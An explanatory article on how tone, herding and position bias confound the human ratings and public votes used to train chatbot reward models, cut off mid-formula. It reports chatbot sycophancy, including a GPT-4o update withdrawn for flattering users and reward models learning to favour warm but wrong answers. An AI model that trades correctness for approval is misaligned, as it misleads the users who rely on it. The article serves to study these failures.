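# Tone and herding confounds in thumbs-up feedback used to train reward models

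## How ratings become a reward, and how tone can distort it

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human ratings. Some ratings come from users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. Others come from people who read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The company uses these ratings to train a second model, the reward model, which scores a reply to a given prompt. The company then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly. People who rate a reply respond both to what it asserts and to its tone, meaning how polite, warm, confident or cheerful it sounds.

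Suppose a user asks whether 1900 was a leap year. One reply correctly but curtly says that it was not, because a century year must be divisible by 400 to be a leap year. Another thanks the user for a lovely question, incorrectly says that 1900 was a leap year because it is divisible by four, and wishes them luck. The user does not know the answer and the second reply's reasoning looks sound, so they rate the warmer reply higher.

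*The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on people searching for information with a chatbot, provides some evidence that warmth can make people agree more with incorrect answers. However, warmth did not significantly change the accuracy of participants' own answers, and only seven participants mentioned it in their comments. Agreeing with an answer is also different from rating it, though a user who believes a wrong answer has little reason to rate it down.

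### From replies to a trained chatbot

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the sequence that later work has largely followed. The researchers first tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on answers that hired contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. This produced the base policy ("policy" is the usual word for the chatbot model under training). For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written replies from best to worst. Ranking K replies gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36. The recorded choice in each comparison is a label. To make the reward model, the researchers removed the last layer of a tuned language model so that it put out a single number, then adjusted the model until its numbers predicted the contractors'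 choices.

The last stage is optimization, during which people no longer rate replies. The policy replies to a prompt, the reward model scores the reply, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty for drifting from the base policy guards against over-optimization, in which further training raises the reward model's scores but lowers real quality. The contractors' habits of judgment, good and bad, therefore affect the chatbot only through the reward model, which applies them to replies no contractor saw.

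Companies now combine several reward signals. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on thumbs data. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users instead of using sound judgment.

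### Two rules for learning from ratings

Both common learning rules use the sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, 1 becomes 73%, and −1 becomes 27%.

For pairwise comparisons the standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results. Writing r(A) for the reward of reply A:

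P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the two replies' rewards matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that the amount added can even differ for every prompt without changing the fit. Comparisons therefore show which of two replies to a prompt people prefer, and how strongly, but not whether either is good.

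The rule also depends on an assumption about raters, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) reconstruct in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. In their account, every reply has a fixed true value, each rater adds a personal bias to each reply, and the rater picks the reply with the larger total. Bradley–Terry follows if the difference between the two biases is drawn afresh each time from a bell-shaped distribution, the logistic, centred on zero. Private quirks fit that description well enough, but a liking for warmth that most raters share is not centred on zero, so the fitting procedure includes it in r.

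Reward models also don't get enough comparisons of any one reply to judge it by its record. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks whole chatbots by public votes and has more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a given reply is typically compared with only one other, once. The model therefore has to predict the score from features of the text, including tone, which every text has.

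Thumbs ratings call for a different rule:

P(up) = sigmoid(r)

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han et al., 2024) describes turning ratings into a reward by training a classifier to separate thumbs-up replies from thumbs-down ones, then using the input to the classifier's sigmoid as the reward. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024), which presents a method for learning from replies marked "desirable" or "undesirable", notes that such data is cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than comparisons between replies. Unlike comparisons, thumbs ratings also set the reward's absolute level, so a reward of zero means an even chance of approval.

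The drawback of a thumbs rating is that it doesn't compare the reply with another reply to the same prompt. Suppose r is the sum of the reply's quality, q, and a term c for everything around it, such as the subject, the user's mood and the earlier conversation. In a comparison, both replies share c, so subtracting one r from the other removes it. This works only if c adds the same amount to both replies. If people want brevity in summaries and length in stories, the prompt changes what counts as quality, and subtraction does not help. In a thumbs rating, c stays. Jung and colleagues imagine a chatbot that writes well and codes badly, so that writing prompts mostly get thumbs up and coding prompts mostly get thumbs down. A classifier can then predict the ratings well by recognising the subject. If c were +1 for writing and −1 for coding, replies of the same middling quality (q = 0) would earn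 approval 73% of the time for writing and 27% for coding.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from single replies instead of pairs. The researchers took a public set of paired comparisons, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. That is encouraging, but the task was easier than learning from live reactions. Because the replies were chosen at random, every prompt was as likely to carry a 1 as a 0, so its subject could not predict the label. In live use, the researchers found that heart reactions to Meta's chatbot clustered in emotional bonding with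 the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and that a model trained on the hearts was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

### The leap-year case in numbers

Suppose correctness adds 1.0 to a reply's reward, warmth adds 1.2, and a reply with neither gets zero. These values are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way with any others.

| Reply | Reward | Chance of a thumbs-up | Chance of beating the curt correct reply |
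|---|---|---|---|
| Curt and wrong | 0 | 50% | 27% |
| Curt and correct | 1.0 | 73% | – |
| Warm and wrong | 1.2 | 77% | 55% |
| Warm and correct | 2.2 | 90% | 77% |

Raters prefer the warm wrong answer to the curt correct one 55% of the time, since sigmoid(1.2 − 1.0) = sigmoid(0.2) = 0.55. They still care about correctness, and pick the correct reply 73% of the time when both are equally warm. An audit that compared only such pairs would therefore miss the effect of tone. The reward model has learned the raters' preferences correctly, recovering the exact weights of 1.0 for correctness and 1.2 for warmth.

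A reply that is both warm and correct earns the highest reward, so the reward does not favour errors when a chatbot can write such a reply. Tone can do harm on prompts where the chatbot cannot, either because it does not know the answer or because the true answer is unwelcome and hard to put warmly. On these prompts, a difference of a few percentage points in the ratings can become a much larger shift in behaviour, since optimization favours whatever scores higher. Warmth can do some damage even when it counts for less than correctness. With warmth valued at 0.8, a warm wrong answer loses to a curt correct one but still gets 45% of the votes, while a curt wrong answer would get 27%.

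### What makes tone a confound

A confound here is something other than the quality being measured that affects the rating and correlates with features of the reply. That correlation distinguishes it from noise. If a rater hits the wrong button one time in twenty, the errors are unrelated to the text and average out with more data. But when a rater enjoys being thanked, the errors correlate with the thanks, so more data only teaches the reward model to repeat them. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that preference labels record which response people preferred "but not why", so a label doesn't show whether a confound affected it.

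Tone can distort a reward model even when raters don't care about it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that work-related prompts tend to draw formal replies. If every work prompt got a formal reply and every casual prompt an informal one, no number of ratings could separate a preference for formality from the effect of the subject. If the two are only correlated, separating them takes a lot of data. Similarly, if the warmer replies in a set of ratings also happened to be more accurate, the reward model could learn to favor warmth when raters were responding to accuracy.

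Courtesy is not an error in itself. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) separates how a reply engages with a person's view from whether it gives way to it. If a user likes a poem that the chatbot would otherwise judge weak, the chatbot can acknowledge the poem's appeal and still name its flaws. It can also be sycophantic without any warmth, by simply saying that it likes the poem too.

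To see what people value, these researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and chose replies that said they had. Language models reworded each reply to be more receptive while keeping the verdict. The 200 participants rated the reworded versions of human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. For replies originally written by a chatbot, the gain was only 0.13, although the rewording changed their tone nearly as much. Perhaps the chatbots' drafts were already civil, and people object to rudeness more than they reward extra warmth. Even participants who thought the poster was in the wrong preferred the reworded replies, so the preference does not seem to come from sympathy for the poster.

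Whether those 1.50 points are a distortion depends on what the rating is for. They belong in a rating of how good the advice is to receive, since a reply that people will listen to is worth more than one they won't, but they are purely a confound in a rating of whether the verdict is right, because the verdict was meant to stay the same. The problem arises when a reply sacrifices correctness for courtesy. A sycophancy test in *FIGS* (2026) isolates that trade-off with 50 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair share the same warm opening and the same reasoning, but one ends with the conclusion that the facts warrant and the other ends by endorsing the user. Any preference within a pair therefore has to come from the conclusion.

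### Who does the rating

Ratings come from three kinds of people, who know different things. Askers, who wrote the question, supply thumbs ratings and sometimes choose between two replies when a company shows them side by side. They know what they wanted but often cannot check the reply they got. Onlookers read exchanges that other people began, and they supply most of the votes on public sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange. Paid raters judge assigned replies under instructions and supply the pairwise comparisons in the classic sequence. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 paid raters, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers conceded that a rater who did not write the prompt may misjudge what its author meant.

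Using askers as raters removes that guesswork but introduces a confound. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask specialised questions, receive replies full of jargon, and like jargon. A reward model trained on their ratings may then favour jargon for everyone. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture, but do not test, that ratings by askers produce more sycophantic reward models than ratings by independent people, because a person whose question rests on a false belief will tend to prefer the reply that shares it.

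Anyone deciding whether a set of ratings is fit for training can put three questions to it.

If raters saw other votes before giving their own, the ratings may reflect herding, the effect of earlier votes on later ones. This can happen with public votes, but not with thumbs-up ratings given in a private chat or comparisons that a paid rater makes alone.

Paid raters judge what they are given, but askers and onlookers choose whether to rate, and they mostly stay silent. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses passive signals, such as a user copying a reply. It models the chance of a recorded copy as the chance that the user liked the reply multiplied by the chance that a user who liked it acted. Suppose factual answers and casual conversation each satisfy half of users, but 40% of satisfied users copy a factual answer and only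 4% copy a line of chat. Users then copy 20% of factual answers and 2% of chat. Anyone who treats silence as dislike will conclude that factual answers are liked ten times as often.

Every rater reads a reply's tone along with its content, so neither hiding the vote count nor paying people to rate every reply shows whether tone affected the rating.

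## Did earlier votes influence later ones? Experiments on voting sites

An answer that gets many votes in its first hour usually gets many more later. This could be herding, or early and late voters could have independently noticed a good answer. Voting records alone can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same pattern and nobody measured the answer's quality separately from its votes.

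To separate the influence of an early vote from the quality of a comment, an experimenter can give randomly chosen comments a false up-vote as their first vote. On average, these comments are no better than the ones left alone. If they still finish with higher scores after the experimenter subtracts the false vote, that vote must have caused the difference.

### False votes on a news site

In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a five-month experiment on a Reddit-like news-sharing site that they could not name for legal reasons. They randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive a false up-vote, a false down-vote or neither (the control group) when posted.

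MIT News reported that the next person to see an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to up-vote it than a control comment. (This is a relative increase, so a 5% chance would become 6.6%.) The up-voted comments had final ratings that averaged 25% higher and were 30% more likely to end with a very high rating. Herding appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT, fun or general news.

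False down-votes had almost no net effect. They drew more down-votes, as herding predicts, but also extra up-votes from readers who seemed to be correcting an unfair rating. According to the review article *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, the down-voted comments ended with slightly higher scores than the control group, but the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers' explanation is that a false vote changed some readers' opinion of the comment, that a false vote in either direction led more readers to vote, and that most votes on the site were up-votes anyway. In an invented example, a control comment gets 40 votes, 28 up and 12 down, for a score of +16. If a false vote raises turnout to 50 and nobody changes their mind, the comment gets 35 up and 15 down, for a score of +20, which is 25% higher. If the false vote is a down-vote and also turns two of the 50 voters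 against the comment, the result is 33 up and 17 down, which is +16 again because the change in opinion cancels the gain from higher turnout.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that whether turnout could account for the whole 25% was a sticking point for the journal's reviewers. The researchers had watched the same users over time, so they could check whether false votes attracted unusually positive or negative people. They found little sign of that, but the share of up-votes did change within groups of users. Taylor concluded that changed opinions were at least one significant part of the effect. Anyone making labels from such votes can remove a pure turnout effect by dividing up-votes by total votes (the share is 70% both before and after in the example), but this can't remove a change of opinion.

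Turnout can also rise because people disagree. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) randomly varied the comments under a racial justice organisation's Facebook posts, which reached about a million US users. Opposing comments raised reactions, comments and link clicks by 15–43%, while supportive ones had little effect. In a companion survey experiment, similar opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and reduced donations to the organisation, so counting the extra activity as approval would have mistaken a fall in support for a rise.

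### Reddit, where down-votes stuck

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reported a different result for down-votes on Reddit. From September 2013 to January 2014, the researchers' program picked the newest post on the site every two minutes and randomly gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. It voted after a random delay of up to an hour and recorded the post's score four days later. A separate program did the same for the newest comment on a fast-rising post. The researchers removed their own votes from the scores. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) had already reported the results for posts.

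| Experiment | Items | Effect of a false up-vote on the average final score | Effect of a false down-vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | 101,281 | +25% | No significant change |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | 93,019 | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | 96,486 | No significant change | −37.4% |

The votes had large effects on the chance of reaching a high score. Up-voted posts were 24.6% more likely than control posts to reach a score of 2,000, and down-voted comments were 46.6% less likely to reach a high score.

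The most likely reason for the disagreement is that votes affect visibility on Reddit. According to Glenski and Weninger, the news site listed comments by time, so readers could still find a down-voted comment and correct its score. Reddit sorts comments by votes and displays only the top 200 by default, so in a long thread a single down-vote may hide a new comment from readers who might correct its score. Glenski and Weninger also think that visibility explains most of the gain for up-voted posts. Their figures therefore combine herding with position bias, and they could not separate the two for comments because they did not record where each comment stood on the page.

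Friendship may also have played a part, since the news site had a network of friends, while Reddit users mostly reply to strangers. Speaking to MIT News, Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, described the corrections on the news site as "friends" stepping in.

The delay before voting explains less of the difference between Reddit and the news site. It hardly mattered for posts. For comments, a false up-vote cast after an hour had no clear effect, so the delays may have hidden some herding on up-votes. But they should also have weakened the effect of false down-votes, and those had a larger negative effect on Reddit than on the news site, where the false votes came immediately.

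Averages are also an unreliable way to compare these groups, because a few items scored in the thousands while most of the Reddit posts ended with a score of 2 or less and most comments got no votes at all. If 999 of 1,000 comments score 2 and one scores 3,000, the average is about 5. If the top comment had scored 1,000 instead, the average would be about 3, a fall of 40%, with the other 999 scores unchanged. The 37.4% drop is probably due in large part to a few comments that didn't reach very high scores, although down-voted comments still averaged significantly less after the researchers removed the top 1% of scores. The finding that up-votes had no effect on comments holds only for the averages. On tests that compare ranks, which are less sensitive to a few huge scores, up-voted comments did differ from the control group.

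The comment experiment has another weakness. Each treatment was supposed to be equally likely, but the groups contained 35,704 up-voted, 31,830 down-voted and 28,952 control comments. Random assignment would almost never produce gaps that large. One possibility is that comments dropped out of the groups at different rates. Something similar happened in *Good Question!*, in which Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave random up-votes to new questions on Stack Overflow, a programming site. They lost 32.8% of the control questions but only 28.5% of those with two up-votes, mainly because of deletions. Early votes can therefore affect which items are in a data set as well as their scores. But deletion would not easily explain why Glenski and Weninger had more down-voted comments than control comments. Their three groups of posts were nearly equal in size, which makes the results for posts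 more trustworthy.

The effects also varied between subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. Among the top 500, 22% had a significant up-vote effect and 21.6% had a significant down-vote effect. A developer who uses votes from one forum therefore can't correct for these effects just by subtracting the site-wide average effect.

### Estimating herding from ordinary records

Most people who work with voting data have no way to plant votes. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) worked from the ordinary records of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and used the time an answer was posted as a stand-in for a random vote. An earlier answer has more time to collect votes, and they argue that this head start has nothing to do with the answer's quality. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument.

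In the simplest case, the calculation is one division:

effect of an early vote = (difference in later votes) / (difference in early votes)

Both differences are between answers posted first and answers posted second. Suppose the first-posted answers get 4 more early votes and 2 more later votes on average. Each early vote then leads to half a later vote. An ordinary regression compares answers with high and low early scores, whatever the reason for the difference. If answers with 4 more early votes also have 4 more later votes, the regression estimate is one later vote per early vote. This is twice as high because answers with more early votes also tend to be better.

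The real analysis had to handle two influences at once, an answer's score and its position on the page, because Stack Exchange sorts answers by score. Dev and colleagues used two measures of timing: how long after the question an answer came, and whether it was the first, second or a later answer. They first predicted each answer's early score and position from its timing, then used those predictions in place of the actual values to explain later votes. They also controlled for the answerer's reputation. The estimates below treat the first 5% of votes on a question's answers as early. Super User is a site about computers.

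| Site | Effect of early score, ordinary regression | Effect of early score, with instruments | Effect of early position, ordinary regression | Effect of early position, with instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.803 | 0.442 | 0.215 | 0.401 |
| Math | 0.802 | 0.359 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| Super User | 1.814 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 1.209 |

Ordinary regression overstated the influence of early votes by 1.8 to 2.3 times and understated the influence of position by up to 1.9 times. Herding remained significant on all three sites, but correcting for it with the ordinary estimates would have overcorrected for early votes and undercorrected for position. Reputation also mattered. The researchers used the popularity of the questions a person had previously answered as the instrument, and found that ordinary regression understated the effect of gold badges, the rarest kind, by 1.6 to 2.2 times.

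These results depend on the assumption that timing affects later votes only through early score and position, which the researchers acknowledge they can't test. *Votes as Social Judgement*, the Crowd Dynamics Lab's plain account of its work, uses the example of a user called Bob to argue that the timing of an answer reveals nothing about its quality. That seems too strong, because experts may answer faster and people who answer late can learn from earlier answers. The method overstates herding if quick answers are better and understates it if late ones are. Controlling for reputation helps only to the extent that reputation reflects expertise.

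### Why more votes may not help

Herding sometimes keeps a worse answer in the lead, which is a bigger problem for a developer than exaggerating the lead of a good one. In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) paid people to choose between two answers to questions such as how many dots a picture contains. The researchers placed one answer above the other in random order. People chose the top answer 52% of the time when they were told nothing about the order, and 59% of the time when it was labelled the most popular, although the order was still random.

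The researchers fitted a model to these choices. With probability p, a person picks the top answer regardless of its quality. Otherwise they judge on merit, and prefer the better answer with probability s. (The full model also allows for random guesses, which don't change the next step.) If the better answer is at the bottom, it gets a share (1 − p)s of the votes. To overtake the worse answer it needs more than half, so:

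s > 1 / (2(1 − p))

The "most popular" label gave an estimated p of 0.21. With p rounded to 0.2, the threshold is 62.5%. If an answer that 60% of people prefer on merit starts at the bottom, it gets only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the votes and stays there. If it starts at the top, it gets 20% + 48% = 68%. Whichever answer gets ahead first therefore tends to stay ahead. In the researchers' simulations, the worse answer could still be on top after 20,000 votes.

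An earlier experiment with music fits this model. *Of Songs and Men* describes an online market that Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up with 48 songs by little-known bands and 14,341 participants. Some participants saw only the songs, while others also saw download counts from one of eight separate "worlds", each with its own history. Stronger social influence made success both more unequal and harder to predict. Burghardt and colleagues point out that the best songs tended to rank high and the worst low, but songs of middling quality could rank anywhere. When two answers are close in quality, even a large number of public votes may not show which is better.

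Dev and colleagues cite two other findings that suggest luck matters on Reddit too. Users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. And when players of an online game judged 400 pairs of images without seeing Reddit's scores or rankings, the scores predicted their preferences poorly. Herding may not be the only reason, since the players may have had different tastes from the original voters.

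### Do chatbot ratings have the same problem?

The experiments apply directly only to ratings from people who can see a score from earlier votes, which they can't in a private chat or when rating alone. Votes that a developer reuses from Reddit or Stack Exchange meet this condition, and thumbs on shared chats would too if a company displayed the count.

A company can also cause herding by showing raters their colleagues' choices, perhaps to help them settle disagreements. The experiment by Burghardt and colleagues is the closest evidence for this situation, because its participants were paid and made pairwise comparisons. The popularity label shifted their choices by 7 percentage points. The effect on trained raters could well be smaller. The participants had the hard task of counting dots by eye, earned nothing extra for a good answer, and spent about two minutes on all ten questions. A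 rater who has time to look up a fact has less reason to rely on other people's choices.

A company could measure the effect on its own raters by adapting the experiment in *To Switch or Not To Switch* (2011). Paid participants chose between two loveseats or two babies, and the researchers showed them made-up tallies of other people's opinions, from 51 against 103 to 9 against 181. The same test with chatbot replies would show how lopsided a tally has to be before raters go along with it.

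Raters can also follow one another without seeing any votes. If a company pays a bonus for agreeing with the majority, raters do best by guessing what the others will choose. In the earlier leap-year example, 55% of raters preferred the warm but wrong answer to the curt correct one. With such a bonus, a rater who knew the warm answer was wrong but expected most colleagues to pick it would earn more by picking it too. Dropping raters who often disagree with the rest creates the same incentive. The voting experiments did not include such payments, so they give no estimate of how often raters would do this. The risk still matters because the usual check on raters is how often they agree, and guessing would raise that rate.

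Reputation might also affect votes. Gold badges won extra votes for answers on Stack Exchange, and a visible model name could do the same for a chatbot's replies when raters compare several models.

### Hiding scores and shuffling the order

Hiding the score until people have voted could reduce this influence, and the dot-counting experiment suggests by how much. Without the popularity label, p was 0.05 instead of 0.21, which lowers the threshold from 63% to 53%. An answer that 60% of people prefer on merit would then overtake a worse one even if it started at the bottom of the page.

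In *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) showed paid participants 100 science stories, with vote counts either hidden or visible, and asked them to vote for the interesting ones. Visible counts affected a story's popularity about half as much as its content or its position did. Participants who opened a story's full text voted for it 50% of the time without counts and 66% of the time with them. Part of that gap may come from selection, since people opened fewer stories when they could see counts, and perhaps those were stories they already expected to like. Hogg and Lerman still concluded that the counts changed people's preferences.

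They also found that showing counts saved participants effort without making the recommendations worse. A site whose visitors want something good to read loses that benefit when it hides scores, but a company loses much less by hiding them because it pays raters to read both replies.

Dev and colleagues warn that voters who can't see scores may rely on other cues, such as what they know about the author from elsewhere. Hiding scores also does little to reduce the effect of position if the site still sorts by score. In Hogg and Lerman's experiments, a story at the top of the list got about five times as much attention as one in the middle.

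Showing answers in random order keeps position bias from deciding which one wins. Suppose the two answers in the model above each spend half their time on top. The better answer's average share is then p/2 + (1 − p)s, which is above half whenever s is. The better answer therefore wins in the long run, even if the bias towards the top is strong, regardless of which answer got ahead first. When p is 0.2 and s is 0.6, the bias reduces its share slightly, from 60% to 58%.

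In an experiment with paid participants, Lerman and Hogg (2014) tried several ways of ordering content (*Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*). According to Glenski and Weninger's summary, random order gave the least biased ratings, whereas sorting by popularity turned small early differences into inconsistent outcomes. But random order also shows people a lot of dull material. For public sites, Burghardt and colleagues suggest shuffling new items, or hiding their scores, only until they have enough votes.

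Pairwise comparisons of chatbot replies don't have this drawback, because the rater reads both replies anyway. Shuffling is still worthwhile when no votes are visible, because people chose the top answer 52% of the time even without a label. If a company always put the newer model's reply first, that small preference would favour the newer model in every comparison. Shuffling turns the preference into noise, and recording which reply came first lets the company check that the shuffle worked. Votes that people have already cast next to a visible score need statistical adjustment, because neither remedy can repair them.

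## Turning public votes into training labels

Developers can train a reward model on public votes. They download questions and answers from a site such as Stack Exchange, pair up answers to the same question, and label the answer with more votes in each pair as better. This gives them millions of comparisons without hiring raters, but herding and position bias in the votes can carry over into the labels. How much bias carries over depends partly on the rule that turns votes into labels.

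### Anthropic's vote scores

An early large-scale example came from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), its researchers added a training stage in which a model learned from millions of public pairs before learning from a much smaller set for the task at hand. For Stack Exchange, they gave each answer a score:

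score = log₂(1 + up-votes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Answers with a negative vote total scored −1. The researchers paired answers to the same question that had different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better, which produced 5.8 million training pairs. An answer with 3 up-votes scores 2 and one with 7 scores 3, so the asker's acceptance raises the score about as much as doubling the votes. Answers with 100 and 120 up-votes both score 7, so they can't form a pair.

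The rounding gives some protection against herding. Suppose herding inflates an answer's votes by 25%, the average effect of a false up-vote in the news-site experiment. That adds at most log₂(1.25) = 0.32 to its score before rounding, so the rounded score rises by at most one. This can turn a tie into a label or a label into a tie, but it can't reverse a label, because the answer would have to gain two points to move from behind to ahead. If the rule compared vote counts, an answer with 10 votes would rise to 12.5 and overtake a better one with 11. Herding that triples an answer's votes can still reverse a label under Anthropic's rule, because going from 10 votes to 30 raises the score from 3 to 5.

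For Reddit, the researchers took pairs of threads that differed only in the last comment and simply labelled the one with more up-votes as better. This gave them 1.1 million pairs. Their 1.4 million Wikipedia pairs relied on edits instead of votes. When an editor had undone suspected vandalism, the researchers labelled the restored text as better.

The extra stage helped models with more than about a billion parameters learn from as few as 500 task-specific pairs. It worked better when the researchers taught the model to label one reply in each pair good and the other bad, instead of ranking them. The gain in accuracy averaged 5 percentage points with 500 task-specific pairs and 2 points with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model often has to unlearn a site's detailed ranking before it can learn a new task.

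### Stanford's timing rule

Unlike Anthropic's two vote rules, the selection rule for the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) depends on when comments were posted. The dataset contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, and in every pair the later comment has the higher score.

Suppose one comment appears at noon and ends with 40 points, and another appears at three o'clock. If the later one ends with 55 points, the pair goes into the dataset with the later comment labelled as better. If it ends with 25, the pair is left out, because the earlier comment's lead might come from three more hours of exposure. (One line of the documentation gives the order backwards. The introduction and the field that records the time gap both make the preferred comment the later one.)

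SHP labels a comment as preferred only if it was posted later and still scored higher, so a head start can't explain its win, but herding after the first votes can. Imagine two equally good comments that would end with 20 and 18 votes, the later one getting 18 because it had less time. If a few lucky early votes lead to herding that raises the later comment's total by 25%, it ends with about 22 and the dataset labels it as better. On Reddit it would also move up the page and gain from position bias. Stanford acknowledges the herding and warns that models trained on SHP may not predict what people would choose independently.

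The rule also does not remove the influence of tone or of the author's reputation, since a comment's tone is the same whenever it is posted. Stanford also notes that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments cite no sources.

The rule may even add a confound, because the preferred comment is always the later one. A reward model could learn to favour signs that a comment came later, such as "to add to what others have said". A developer could check for this by training a classifier to guess from the text alone which of two comments came later, using all pairs from the same posts, including those SHP leaves out. If the classifier does well, the reward model could be using the same clues.

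SHP also includes only comments with a score of at least 2. Reddit comments start at 1, so the dataset has none that readers voted down overall. A reward model trained only on SHP learns to choose between replies that people liked, which prepares it poorly to recognise bad ones.

### Which datasets are still in use?

The largest recent example is from Qwen, Alibaba's AI team. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, labelling the answer with more net votes (up-votes minus down-votes) as better. The asker's acceptance counted as one extra up-vote, which for a popular answer is much less weight than Anthropic's rule gives it. *WorldPM* describes no adjustment for posting time.

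They then continued training one of these models on Qwen's own preference data and used it as the reward model for a chatbot. Compared with a reward model not trained on the public votes, it raised the chatbot's scores on five internal tests by 1 to 8 points, with the largest gain in coding. Public votes therefore contain useful information despite their biases. In a smaller comparison with 800,000 pairs from each site, Stack Exchange data gave better results than Reddit or Quora data on all five sets of tests.

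SHP is also still used, at least in research. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses it for evaluation, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains on four of its subreddits. The second paper scores its results on those subreddits with SteamSHP, a model that Stanford trained partly on SHP. A bias in the votes is hard to detect this way because SteamSHP was trained on the same votes. If Reddit voters like a confident tone, a chatbot that becomes more confident may look better aligned.

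Developers can also download ready-made Stack Exchange pairs. Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired* has more than 10 million, with at most 10 per question. PyTorch's torchtune training library has a function, *stack_exchange_paired_dataset*, that loads them. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a larger successor to SHP, covers Reddit and Stack Exchange. Stack Overflow sells AI developers more than 58 million questions and answers along with "feedback signals from users and moderators", but that doesn't show whether buyers use the votes as labels. Anthropic did not release its Reddit pairs, according to Stanford.

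| Dataset | Pairs | Which reply counts as better | Timing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues, Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | Higher rounded score | None described |
| Askell and colleagues, Reddit | 1.1 million | More up-votes | None described |
| SHP, Reddit | 385,000 | Higher score | Winner must be later |
| *StackExchange Paired* | Over 10 million | Higher rating | None described |
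| *WorldPM*, Stack Exchange | 15 million | More net votes | None described |

One possible remedy is to keep only pairs in which one reply won by a wide margin. Stanford researchers found that training on comments with at least twice their rival's score improved accuracy on most test pairs. But those test pairs were also labeled by Reddit votes, which contain the same herding. Wang and colleagues tested their models on other data and found little benefit. On one public test of reward models, training on pairs with a margin of 11 or more votes gave 85.2% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for margins of one or two. On another, wide margins gave 71.1% and narrow ones 75.2%. These mixed results are what we'd expect if herding inflates many wide leads, although they could also mean that narrow leads are already fairly reliable.

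### Adjusting each vote for its circumstances

Final scores don't show the circumstances in which people voted. An up-vote for a low-scoring answer at the bottom of the page is probably stronger evidence of quality than an up-vote for the popular answer at the top. In *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, Liu, Wang and Lee (2025) try to estimate how people would have voted if every answer had been shown in the same position with the same earlier votes.

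They start from Stack Exchange's records up to October 2022 and put the votes on each question's answers in the order they were cast. This lets them reconstruct how many up-votes and down-votes an answer had, and where it ranked on the page, before each vote. They drop each answer's first vote because there were no earlier votes on that answer to influence it. They also drop all votes on an answer after the asker accepted it, because the site used to pin accepted answers to the top.

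Next they draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Earlier votes determine the answer's rank and the score a reader sees. Score, rank and features visible at a glance, such as length, influence which answer the reader opens. The text then shapes the reader's opinion of its quality. That opinion influences the vote, as do the score, the rank and the visible features. The new vote then counts among the earlier votes for the next reader.

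The graph leads to a formula for the chance that a vote is an up-vote:

P(up) = sigmoid(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

- q is the quality of the answer, which the method is meant to find.
- R is the share of the answer's earlier votes that were up-votes, and λ (lambda) is how strongly voters in that community follow it.
- L is the answer's length relative to the other answers, and ν (nu) is the effect of length on that question.
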